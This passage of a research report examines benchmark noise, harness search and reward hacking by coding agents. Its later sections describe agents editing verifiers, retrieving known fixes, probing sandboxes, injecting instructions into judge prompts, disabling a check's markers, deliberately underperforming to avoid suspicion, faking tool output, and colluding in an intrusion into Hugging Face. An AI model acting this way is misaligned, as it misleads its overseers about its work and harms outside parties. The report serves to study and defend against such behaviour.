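The invented numbers are similar to measured ones. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve agent set-ups ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues from GitHub. Depending on the set-up, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points. With the same randomness per task, the standard deviation on a benchmark of 89 tasks would be 1.7 to 4.3 points. Setting the model's temperature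 to zero, which in theory makes its output deterministic, did not remove the variation. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and these small differences grew into different approaches to the task.

Small gains therefore take many runs to confirm. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, which found that detecting a 2-point gain on the 500 tasks takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point gain about 36. With 89 tasks and the same noise per task, detecting a 2-point gain would take about 50 runs. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page lists margins of error of 1.8 to 2.3 points for its top entries, and second and third place are 0.6 points apart.

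Luck on this scale cannot explain a rise as large as AgentFlow's, from 35.2% to 84.3%. But it could explain all of Meta-Harness's 1.7-point lead over the hand-built Terminus-KIRA, unless the final evaluation averaged several fresh runs.

Many searches build on a current best harness and accept any change that scores higher. The harness can also get worse while the search log shows steady progress. A change that lowers the true pass rate by one standard deviation of the measurement noise still looks like an improvement about 16% of the time. Hu and Tang calculate that the measurement error in those cases averages 1.53 standard deviations, so the log records a gain of about half a standard deviation where there was a loss of one. Harmful changes are also common. In their experiments, language models rewrote their own instructions, and after the first rewrite only 4% to 39% of new versions were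 better than the one they replaced.

### Luck between runs and fit to the tasks

Rerunning the winner on the same tasks would, on average, remove the 4.6 points of luck in the example, but it would not remove a gain that comes from fitting those tasks. Suppose a harness has a rule that helps with five of the 89 tasks but does as much harm as good on command-line work in general. The rule would help in every rerun, and only new tasks would show that the harness is no better overall.

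The smaller a search set is, the easier it is to find a change that happens to suit it. Hu and Tang measured this on short classification questions and school mathematics problems. Their loops reused one selection set for many generations, and they scored the final instructions on 600 other questions. With 16 questions in the selection set, the final selection score was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on new questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Agent tasks are longer and more varied, so these figures don't carry over directly to a benchmark like Terminal-Bench, but its 89 tasks are a small set by this standard.

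Optimising a harness on Terminal-Bench 2 could also fit it to faults in the benchmark. According to Snorkel AI, version 2.1 repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Some relied on external software that had changed since the benchmark was built. Others allowed too little time or memory for valid solutions, or had instructions that did not match the tests. A search on the old version could have raised the score by making the agent hurry, even if hurrying made its work worse on properly specified tasks. Terminal-Bench has since recalibrated time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts than version 3.0 and so less noise.

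### Harness search against repeated attempts

A search uses many attempts at the benchmark's tasks, which an agent could instead use to solve the tasks directly. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on Terminal-Bench 2.1, using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Each method was allowed five attempts per task and started from a minimal harness with a single command-line tool.

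In parallel sampling, the agent makes five independent attempts with the starting harness and submits one. In sequential refinement, each attempt builds on a summary of the one before. Harness evolution, the search loop from earlier sections, revises one harness for all tasks, while harness scaling revises the harness separately for each task. Wang and colleagues ran every method with and without access to the benchmark's tests. Without the tests, the model judged its own attempts.

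These are the average pass rates over the three models, in percent. Pass@1 is the chance of success in one attempt, and pass@5 is the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts.

| Method | Without tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
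| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Wang and colleagues measured the unchanged harness again for the second experiment, so it appears twice, at 68.2 and 67.6. For GPT-5.4 mini alone, the two measurements differ by 2.5 points, even though each is an average of two runs.

With tests available, parallel sampling beats harness evolution by 12.3 points on pass@1, but the two scores measure different things. Parallel sampling submits any attempt that passes the tests, so it fails a task only if all five attempts fail, which makes its pass@1 and pass@5 identical. The pass@1 for harness evolution measures single attempts, without using the tests to choose between them. In the example with 19 uncertain tasks, an agent with five attempts solves each of those tasks with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%, which raises its pass rate from 78% to 88% with no change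 to the harness.

On pass@5, where both methods get credit for any success in five attempts, the gap shrinks to 3.0 points. Most of the remaining gap comes from GPT-5.4 mini. With GPT-5.4, harness evolution is ahead, at 89.3% against 87.1% for the other method.

The comparison without tests is fairer, and it also favours sampling. Letting the model pick the best of its own five attempts gained 4.1 points, while harness evolution ended slightly below the starting harness. However, the budgets were matched only for the tasks in the experiment. Parallel sampling needs five attempts at every future task, whereas an evolved harness can be reused without extra attempts. A harness can also include parallel sampling, as AgentFlow's did in the last phase of its search.

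The 82.0 is therefore weak evidence against harness search as a way to build a reusable agent. The 69.7 is stronger evidence, because a better harness should raise the success rate of single attempts, and the evolved harnesses raised it by only 2.1 points. With the noise from the worked example, the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so even this gain could be luck.

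Wang and colleagues then split the benchmark into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing the final harness and 34 for the test. On the 34 test tasks, the evolved harness gained 1.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, scored the same with GPT-5.4 and lost 1.4 points with GPT-5.4 mini. The average stayed at 63.2%. When the search budget was doubled with Claude Opus 4.6, the harness lost 0.3 points instead of gaining 1.2.

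They read this as a strong tendency to overfit. The result rules out a large general improvement, but a test on 34 tasks is too coarse to show much more. If the share of uncertain tasks is the same as in the worked example, the average difference has a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, even over three models and two runs each, so a true gain of 2 points could easily have gone unnoticed. The search had also gained very little on its own tasks, so there was little improvement that could fail to carry over to the test.

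The edits help explain why the effect was small. Harness evolution mostly added sensible general rules, such as producing the required files early and copying fragile data before changing it. Harness scaling recorded facts about particular tasks, such as which version of a required tool to install for a task that involves building a compiler. Wang and colleagues note that a competent agent can often find such facts within a single attempt, so recording them saves time but seldom turns a failure into a success. A group of hard tasks stayed unsolved regardless of the harness's instructions.

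The gains were much larger on long games. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small visual games without instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules and the goal. Its score compares the number of actions the agent needs with the number a human needs. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 over 25 games with a fixed harness, and 77.5 when it could write its own notes, skills and tools during play. It did better with the harness it could change in 19 games and worse in four, a split that luck would rarely produce. The weaker GPT-5.6 Terra's average rose from 21.1 to 38.2. In one game, Terra had misread the symbols on the screen, and with notes alone it cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions. Once it could write tools that compared symbols pixel by pixel, it cleared all six in 256 actions.

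On five game and simulation tasks from another benchmark, EdgeBench, the gains over a fixed harness were 13.3% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 8.5% with GPT-5.4. In all these games, the harness adapts by design to the one game the agent is playing, so the results are evidence that harness changes can matter a great deal, but not that one harness transfers to other tasks.

### Recovered failures and broken successes

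A change that helps on one benchmark can lower the pass rate on another. *TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced Meta-Harness with the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The search ran on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes, and the result was tested on the 113 tasks of DeepSWE v1.1, which come from different code repositories. The new harness gained 2.0 points on the tasks it was developed on, but on DeepSWE the pass rate fell from 73.2% to 69.0%.

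This search was much smaller than the original, with only one candidate. The loss is also uncertain because, out of 339 attempts, about 43 went from failure to success and about 57 from success to failure. The result is better evidence that a gain on the search tasks can fail to carry over than that Meta-Harness usually does harm.

Xia and colleagues use these two flows to work out when a new harness helps. Let p₀ be the success rate of the old harness, r the share of its failures that the new harness turns into successes, and q the share of its successes that the new harness turns into failures. The change in the pass rate is

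$$\Delta = (1-p_0)\,r - p_0\,q$$

This is positive exactly when

$$q < \frac{r(1-p_0)}{p_0}$$

If the old harness succeeds half the time, the new one helps as long as the share of successes it breaks is smaller than the share of failures it recovers. At a success rate of 90%, there are nine successes for each failure, so a new harness that recovers 45% of the failures must break fewer than 5% of the successes. A broadly applied rule therefore does more harm when the agent already succeeds more often.

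The Meta-Harness reproduction recovered 47% of the old harness's failures on DeepSWE. With p₀ at 0.732, it could break at most 17% of the successes without a net loss, but it broke 23%. Some of these changes are luck. In the worked example, a second run of the same harness would "recover" 24% of the first run's failures and "break" 7% of its successes. These gains and losses cancel exactly, so luck inflates both r and q but does not favour either harness on average.

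TransHarness is a method for making changes that break fewer successes. It starts from 300 recorded attempts, three at each of the 100 source tasks, and looks for tasks where the agent succeeded once and failed once. A language model compares the two attempts and writes a rule with two parts: a trigger, which decides when the rule applies, and guidance, which tells the agent what to check. The rule may not contain the answer to the source task. Each candidate then goes through three steps:

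1. **Review.** A second model checks the diagnosis and narrows the guidance. One rule told the agent to run the existing tests and fix any failures. The reviewer limited the repairs to failures that the agent's own change had caused, because a successful attempt had rightly left an unrelated failure alone.
2. **Replay.** The system applies the trigger to pairs of successful and failed attempts at other source tasks. It rejects the rule if the trigger fires on both attempts in at least 90% of the pairs. It also rejects the rule if the trigger singles out successful attempts more often than failed ones.
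3. **Selection.** A separate model judges whether the evidence supports the diagnosis, whether the rule is independent of the source solution, and whether any correction it demands rests on a failed check or an explicit requirement. A rule has to pass on all three.

The final harness for this experiment had seven rules and scored 76.4% on DeepSWE, a gain of 3.2 points. It recovered 48% of failures, about as many as the Meta-Harness reproduction, but broke only 13% of successes. When Xia and colleagues kept the triggers but gave a fixed correction instead of advice to check, the score fell to 65.5%, well below the original harness. This supports their explanation that remembered fixes do harm on tasks with different requirements.

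The 3.2-point gain is uncertain on its own. Its 95% interval runs from −2.4 to 8.8 points, and the gains in the three separate runs were 6.2, 3.5 and 0.0 points. The full set of twelve comparisons is stronger evidence. Xia and colleagues tested three models, each in two harnesses, on both DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1, and every pass rate rose, by 1.1 to 7.9 points. The comparisons share tasks, so they are not fully independent, but all twelve would seldom rise by luck alone.

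### Improvements that carried over

Meta-Harness itself did better in the two experiments where its developers kept the test data separate. In text classification, Lee and colleagues searched for a harness on three datasets and then tested the selected one on nine others. It averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for ACE, the best hand-designed alternative, and was the most accurate on six of the nine. Its lead over ACE had been 7.7 points on unseen items from the three original datasets, so it kept more than a third of that lead on the new ones. The rest may have been specific to the original datasets.

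In the mathematics experiment, Lee and colleagues searched for a harness that finds useful solved problems in a large collection and shows them to the model. They chose it by its results with GPT-OSS-20B on 250 problems, then tested it on 200 unseen olympiad-level problems with that model and four others. Accuracy rose for all five models, by an average of 4.7 points over no retrieval. The gain carried over to new problems and models, but much of it came from adding retrieval at all, since a standard keyword search called BM25 scored only 1.3 points lower than the evolved harness.

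In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of a harness are worth optimising. They divided its text into four parts: the agent's role, its strategy, the format of its commands, and rules for controlling its own behaviour. They used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and tested on 134 tasks not used for optimisation.

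Optimising only the control rules raised the success rate from 64.2% to 76.1%, while optimising any other part alone made no significant difference. The new rules told the agent not to repeat an action that had no effect, to open closed containers before taking things from them, to check that it was holding an object before putting it down, and to stop once it had reached the goal. These rules address mistakes that recur across household tasks, so the improvement may plausibly carry over to other tasks of that kind.

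The 11.9-point gain is probably an overestimate, because Nguyen and colleagues identified the best of the four parts from the same test results they report. Two further searches on the control rules, with larger budgets, gained 8.2 and 5.2 points on the same test tasks, but neither gain was statistically significant. All three results were gains, so a real gain is likely, but its size is unclear.

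Optimising all four parts together brought almost no gain because the budget of 64 trial runs left 16 for each part, too few for the optimiser to accept even one change. All four parts stayed empty, so the final harness was identical to the original. It still scored 65.7% against the original's 64.2%, and the empty harness reached 67.2% in another set of runs. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the optimiser found no control rule worth keeping even when it could use the whole budget to look for one. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the model's failures there had no common cause that a general rule could fix.

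There is less evidence from stronger models. *DarwinX* (2026) reports that a harness evolved on 94 command-line tasks solved three more of 41 unseen tasks than the starting harness, both with Claude Opus 4.8 and with GPT-5.5. Each result comes from single attempts, and a difference of three tasks could be luck, but getting the same result with a second model makes a real gain more likely.

How much of an improvement carries over also depends on how different the new tasks are. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an optimiser spent four rounds adapting the Claude Code harness to three tasks in which an agent makes computer systems run faster. The gain was largest on those three tasks. It carried over to other tasks of the same kind, including when a different model was used, but there was no clear gain on unrelated kinds of research task.

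## How can an agent pass hidden tests without doing the task?

Luck and overfitting inflate the score of an agent that attempts the task. An agent can also pass without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking, and it does not need to read the hidden tests to do this. The result depends on the tests, the program that runs them, the files on the machine and sometimes a language model that grades the answer. A weakness in any of these can let the agent pass.

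### Four weak points

The tests may check too little. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a repair task for a tool that had to accept whole directories as input. One wrong fix picked up only the two file types named in the examples and skipped any others the user had configured, yet it earned the full reward. They had a language model look for such fixes in 17,861 training tasks from three public collections. In 5,351 of the tasks (30%), a plausible but wrong fix got the full reward. This share is approximate because the language model judged whether a fix was wrong, although running the tests determined whether it passed.

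The agent may be able to alter the verifier. SWE-bench Verified, like Terminal-Bench, runs its tests in a container that the agent's work has changed. Its evaluator first restores the original test files but leaves other files the agent has added. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that one added file can make the test software report a pass for every test, whatever the code does.

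The answers may be within reach. Benchmark designers often build tasks from bugs that a project has already fixed, and the fix may still be in the project's version history or on the web. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a run in which the agent searched the history for the number of a bug report before editing any code. A single query led it to the developers' own fix. (The benchmark normally deletes this history, and its designers left it in only for this case study.)

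In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain, at the coding-tool company Cursor, measured how looking up known fixes affects a benchmark score. A language model read 731 records of Claude Opus 4.8 working on SWE-bench Pro, without seeing which attempts had passed, and judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the known fix. When Cursor removed the version history and restricted internet access, the pass rate fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14 points, so the agent could apparently have solved about three quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix. The pass rate of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%. Some of each drop may have occurred because honest work also needed the internet.

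Encoding the answers does not always protect them. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that its questions came from the BrowseComp benchmark, then tried to find the answer key online and decode it. Anthropic documented sixteen failed attempts and two successful ones.

When a language model grades the answers, an agent may be able to pass by putting grading instructions in its answer. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, uses a language model to judge some answers. Wang and colleagues found that WebArena inserts the agent's answer into the judge's prompt without marking where the answer begins and ends, so text in the answer about how to grade it can look like part of the judge's instructions. Terminal-Bench does not have this weakness because it grades with test scripts.

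### An automated audit of ten benchmarks

Wang and colleagues published their audit in May 2026. They built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to attack benchmarks. BenchJack first reads a benchmark's code and maps the points where data from the agent under test reaches the evaluator. It then checks for eight classes of flaw, partly with ordinary code-scanning tools, and records each flaw's location, severity and affected tasks. Finally, it writes an exploit that aims for the highest possible score without solving anything. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal evaluation.

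BenchJack found 219 distinct flaws in ten benchmarks. Its exploits achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving a single task. On the tenth, AgentBench, which mixes several kinds of task, the exploit passed all the tasks in one database section but less than 90% of the benchmark overall.

| Main flaw behind the exploit | Benchmarks (number of tasks) |
|---|---|
| Agent and verifier share an environment | Terminal-Bench (89), SkillsBench (88) |
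| Verifier trusts output that the agent can influence | SWE-bench Verified (500), OSWorld (369) |
| Shared environment and trusted output | SWE-bench Pro (731), FrontierSWE (17) |
| Verifier runs text from the agent as code | NetArena (5,030), AgentBench (903) |
| Answers within reach and loose scoring | WebArena (812), MLE-bench (75) |

In eight of the ten, the decisive weakness was that the agent could influence the verifier. Persuading a grading model was not the main route on any of them.

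Most of the 219 flaws affect either a single task or the whole benchmark. A flaw in the whole benchmark can allow a trick that passes every task, like the one found in one harness in a thousand in the earlier example. On Terminal-Bench, BenchJack's exploit scored higher than AgentFlow's 84.3% without solving any tasks. A high pass rate alone therefore can't rule out cheating, though this isn't evidence that AgentFlow cheated.

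The audit proves that the flaws exist and that a program can exploit them, but it is not evidence that ordinary agents do so. BenchJack could read the evaluator's source code and was told to break it, while an agent in a normal run has a task to solve and would have to find the flaw along the way.

Some agents find ways to pass tests without doing the task. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed SWE-bench score of 81.4%, which got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the version history. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents problems in an environment where the agents could easily write code for the specific test cases or edit the test files, and observed explicit reward hacking.

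Wang and colleagues also had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks. After one round of repairs, the original exploits scored close to zero. But when BenchJack attacked the repaired versions again, only four of the repairs had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the benchmarks' basic design. As long as the agent and the verifier share an environment, a patch can block one exploit and leave others available.

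They continued with the four benchmarks that had sounder designs: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Over three rounds of attack and repair, the share of hackable tasks fell from near 100% to under 10%. It reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld, meaning that BenchJack found no further exploits there. Claude Code did both the attacking and the repairing, so it may have missed the same flaws in both roles. The repaired verifiers may also reject some correct solutions, which the share of hackable tasks doesn't measure.

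### Searching for answers after the leaks are closed

Closing one leak protects the score, but agents may keep looking for others. Gui (2026) tested this in *Coding or Cheating?* with 20 tasks from three large open-source projects: the Linux kernel, the FFmpeg video software and the LLVM compiler tools. Gui removed all later changes from the projects' histories, blocked the network and kept installed software to a minimum. The agents could read files but not edit them, so they had to work out a fix by analysis. Eight models from the DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, MiMo and MiniMax families attempted each task three times in the same harness. Claude Opus 4.8 was the baseline.

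Gui sorted the attempts to find answers into three levels of severity. At the lowest level, the agent uses normal version-control commands to look for later versions of the code, or tries to download them. At the middle level, it searches the version-control system's internal storage for changes that no longer appear in the history. At the highest level, it searches the rest of the machine for a newer copy of the code or for the hidden tests, or it probes the limits of the sandbox. Gui did not count routine looks through the project's history or fixes that the model remembered from its training data.

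The agents typically began by trying to do the task themselves and searched for an existing answer when they got stuck. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went through all three levels on a timing bug in Linux's networking code. It wrote in its reasoning that the task looked like a benchmark and that the designers might have left the fix in the repository. It searched the project's branches and internal storage, tried to reach the kernel's website, and looked through the machine's package caches. It found nothing and used its own plan instead.

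Nearly every model made such attempts. On the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, Gui recorded attempts by MiniMax M3.1 Flash on nine and by Kimi K2.7 on only one. Kimi's one task involved a build failure, and Gui accepts that inspecting the installed packages was probably ordinary engineering there. Claude Opus 4.8's only recorded attempts were on that same task.

Other entries may also be innocent. The highest severity level includes listing the machine's header files, which Gui recorded for a task about missing headers. An engineer fixing a bug might also sensibly check whether the project has already fixed it, though this explains a visit to the project's website better than a search for deleted changes.

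Models' attempts to find answers were concentrated on the harder tasks. Gui measured difficulty by how much the reward varied between repeated attempts at a task. No model searched for answers when correcting an email address in a copyright notice or adding a file-type label to an image format, which were among the tasks with the least variation. Seven of the eight models did on an LLVM debugging task with much more variation. But reward also varies little on tasks that agents always fail, so high variation indicates tasks the models sometimes solve, which aren't necessarily the hardest. The trend is also based on only 20 tasks.

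### Did leaky training environments teach the habit?

Gui's explanation is that the models learned to search for answers during reinforcement learning, in training environments where the answers were accessible. The experiment did not involve training any models, so it could not test this explanation.

Such leaks are common in training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that 60 training environments gave the model some form of the reference answer. In one collection, every failed submission returned the name and result of each hidden test. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models copied fixes from version history and leftover copies of the code during both training and evaluation.

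In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence that a model can learn the behaviour from a leak. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on tasks whose repositories still contained the later history, including the fixes. The share of attempts using a version-control command that reached history from after the task's starting point rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. The behaviour added 0.30 to mean reward, where a solved task earns 1.

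Closing one leak during training may not stop an agent from looking for others. *Avalon-M1* reports an audit of 66 sessions after the version history in one collection had been cleaned. In 24 of them, the agent had fetched the repository or the fix from GitHub.

Training could also explain why agents search more on hard tasks. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) found that early hacking emerged 2.4 times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. The training method compares a group of attempts at the same task and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. Suppose one of 16 attempts succeeds through a shortcut. On an easy task where 12 honest attempts also succeed, the average reward is 13/16, so the shortcut earns 3/16 more than average. On a hard task where every honest attempt fails, the average is 1/16 and the shortcut earns 15/16 more. By this measure, training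 reinforces the shortcut five times as strongly on the hard task.

*Investigating reward hacking*, by the open research group EleutherAI, reports that it was unexpectedly hard to produce reward hacking through reinforcement learning. The group suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a propensity to hack from one coding problem to another. In its fine-tuning experiments, GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily. These results are compatible with the rise to 99% in *Arctic-SWE*, because one kind of leak was useful repeatedly there, while EleutherAI's problems involve 26 types of exploit.

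The results for Claude Opus 4.8 are harder to explain as a fixed habit. Gui saw no real attempts to find answers and concluded that the problem in earlier Claude models had been resolved. Yet in Jain's audit, the same model retrieved the known fix in most of its successful attempts. The two studies used different tasks, prompts and network access, and Jain notes that attempts to find answers became more frequent when the prompt told the model to work without stopping. Finding no such attempts in one setting is therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave in another.

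Leaky training can produce the behaviour Gui observed and is a plausible cause of it, but Gui presents no evidence about how developers trained the eight models. One could test this directly by training two copies of one model, one with the leaks and one without, and comparing how often each searches a sealed environment for answers.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, the benchmark in which agents must turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. An agent proves success by retrieving a secret string, called a flag, from the target program.

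OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies attempts to look up solutions online as a primary cause of the incident. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Agents that were supposed to work separately had set up a shared message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198.

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents that cheated usually had an impossible task, because the specified vulnerability did not allow a working attack.

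Within hours, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, so they could produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained through the intended vulnerability. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys.

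The agents were trying to get past a stricter check that they expected but that OpenAI's version of the benchmark did not have. The real verifier checked so little that they could have passed with the flags they already had, and OpenAI confirms that the attack did not improve their score.

METR's findings are limited because its investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July, and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand long transcripts. They describe these agents as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts contained command results that the agents under study had faked while testing ways to deceive the scorer. The fakes METR noticed were all small tests, but it could not rule out having missed more elaborate ones. An auditor therefore can't assume that such transcripts accurately record what the agent did.

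METR's remit didn't include how the behaviour arose in training, but OpenAI found that attempts to find hidden files or evaluation code and to probe the limits of tools became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. The training then reinforced these attempts, and OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to the incident. The finding fits Gui's explanation, but OpenAI describes no comparison run without the reinforcement, so it is unclear how much of the later behaviour the reinforcement caused.

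## Does stronger optimisation produce more gaming?

Gao and colleagues found that performance on a goal fell as optimisation increased, but they studied chat answers judged by a neural network. For agents, the evidence on harness search differs from that on training.

### A perfect score from missing markers

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It starts as a simple harness around a fixed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its benchmark runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system tests the new version and archives it if it can still edit code.

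In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to correct a flaw in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text instead of calling the tool. In one case, it wrote that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds, although none had run.

To detect invented tool calls, the harness added special markers to the log whenever the agent actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each version of the agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks and could earn up to 2 points on each. It earned one point if the log contained no invented calls, and a second if it also used tools in every call to the model.

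The search ran for 150 rounds. Agent 96 averaged 1.67 points without gaming the check. It came from a line of versions that tried fixes such as deleting invented tool calls from the model's text. Agent 114 got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications to the original. It had replaced the markers that the check looked for with a different log format, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model could still invent tool calls, but the check could no longer detect them.

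The archive keeps the history of every version, so Zhang and colleagues could trace agent 114's perfect score to the edit that contained the trick. A comment in the new code describes the edit as a switch to a structured format, which looks like routine tidying. A reviewer would have to know how the check worked to see the problem.

The agent could not read the checking functions while it was modifying itself. Zhang and colleagues report that this kind of gaming was more frequent when the agent could read them, but they give no figures.

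If the agents are numbered in order of creation, a search that stopped after 100 would have returned the honest agent, while the longer search returned the gamed one. This fits the idea that more optimisation produces more gaming, but the evidence comes from a single run. The gamed agent was also only two edits from the start, so the length of the search probably mattered less than what the agent was able to change. The check depended on a log written by the agent's own code, so an ordinary edit to that code could disable the check.

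In the main experiment, by contrast, the gain probably did not come mainly from gaming the benchmark. After 80 rounds of search, the pass rate on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. The resulting agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark that the search had not used, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. Gaming SWE-bench would be unlikely to improve results on a different benchmark that much.

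Many groups now run searches of this kind. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) surveys 31 works on harness engineering and self-improving agents from 2025 and 2026. Researchers would have to count the gamed candidates after different numbers of rounds to find out whether gaming grows with search. Zhang and colleagues did not do this.

Gamed results may also become harder to notice. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct labels for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This happened in a single task rather than a harness search, but if a search received such a score, there would be no perfect result to prompt an inspection.

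### DeepSeek-V3 and its reinforcement-trained relative

Researchers can study the effect of training by comparing models that have had more reinforcement learning with models that have had less. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks such as cleaning data or tracing a fault through service logs. Each task had an honest solution but also shortcuts of a kind common in public benchmarks. A program flagged runs whose logs contained evidence that the agent had read the grader's files, altered the evaluation or faked an intermediate result. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found three false alarms and no misses.

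In one task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small machine-learning model. It read the submission checker, worked out that the checker never loads the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures.

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and pretraining, but V3 exploited a shortcut in 0.6% of cases (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). Thaman scored 240 separate steps and 35 chains of steps for each model, so these rates correspond to about two exploits by V3 and 38 by R1-Zero, a difference too large to be due to chance.

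However, V3 and R1-Zero differ in more than their use of reinforcement learning. V3's later training relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, while R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero may cheat more because reinforcement learning rewarded cheating, or because it never saw the examples that taught V3 how to behave. Thaman acknowledges that the comparison is observational and does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Testing a related model that had both kinds of training would help separate the two explanations.

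Thaman finds the same pattern at other companies. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a gaming rate of 0.9%, while its reasoning models, which had extended reinforcement learning, ranged from 6.8% for o1 to 11.8% for o3. The Anthropic pair is less convincing. Thaman classes Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.9%) as more reasoning-focused than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.0%), but Sonnet 4.5 is also newer, so the difference could equally come from Anthropic reducing gaming between generations.

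The same models also cheated more when the tasks were harder to complete honestly. Thaman made versions of the tasks with more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks, but left the available shortcuts unchanged. The median number of tool calls in successful honest attempts rose from 12 to 23. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero and from 0.0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The increase for Sonnet 4.5 could be chance on its own, but chance is very unlikely to explain an increase in all 13 models. A low exploit rate on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model will rarely cheat on hard ones.

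### One training run at four points

Comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in one training run, avoids the problem with the DeepSeek pair. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, had four checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training.

They measured reward-seeking, the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model doesn't have to game anything. It behaves well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour, so ordinary tests can't distinguish it from a model that does what its developers intend.

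The method changes the model's beliefs and looks for a change in behaviour:

1. A language model writes thousands of articles, memos and transcripts about an invented world. In this world the grader rewards some feature of the code, such as single quotes, and another authority, such as the users, prefers the opposite.
2. It writes a second set with the two preferences swapped.
3. Højmark and colleagues train one copy of the checkpoint on each set. The documents describe what each authority prefers and never show a model acting on it.
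4. Both copies do the same tasks, and the difference between them shows whose preference the model follows.

The opposing preference is needed because a model that learned only what the grader likes might assume that users like it too. Højmark and colleagues put the beliefs into the weights rather than a prompt because a model might disbelieve the prompt or suspect a test.

Let p be the share of results that have a certain feature in the copy trained to believe that the grader prefers it and the other authority does not. Let q be the same share in the copy trained to believe the reverse. The measure is the difference between their log-odds:

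$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A positive value means the model agrees with the grader. Log-odds keep the measure usable when a feature is already very common or very rare.

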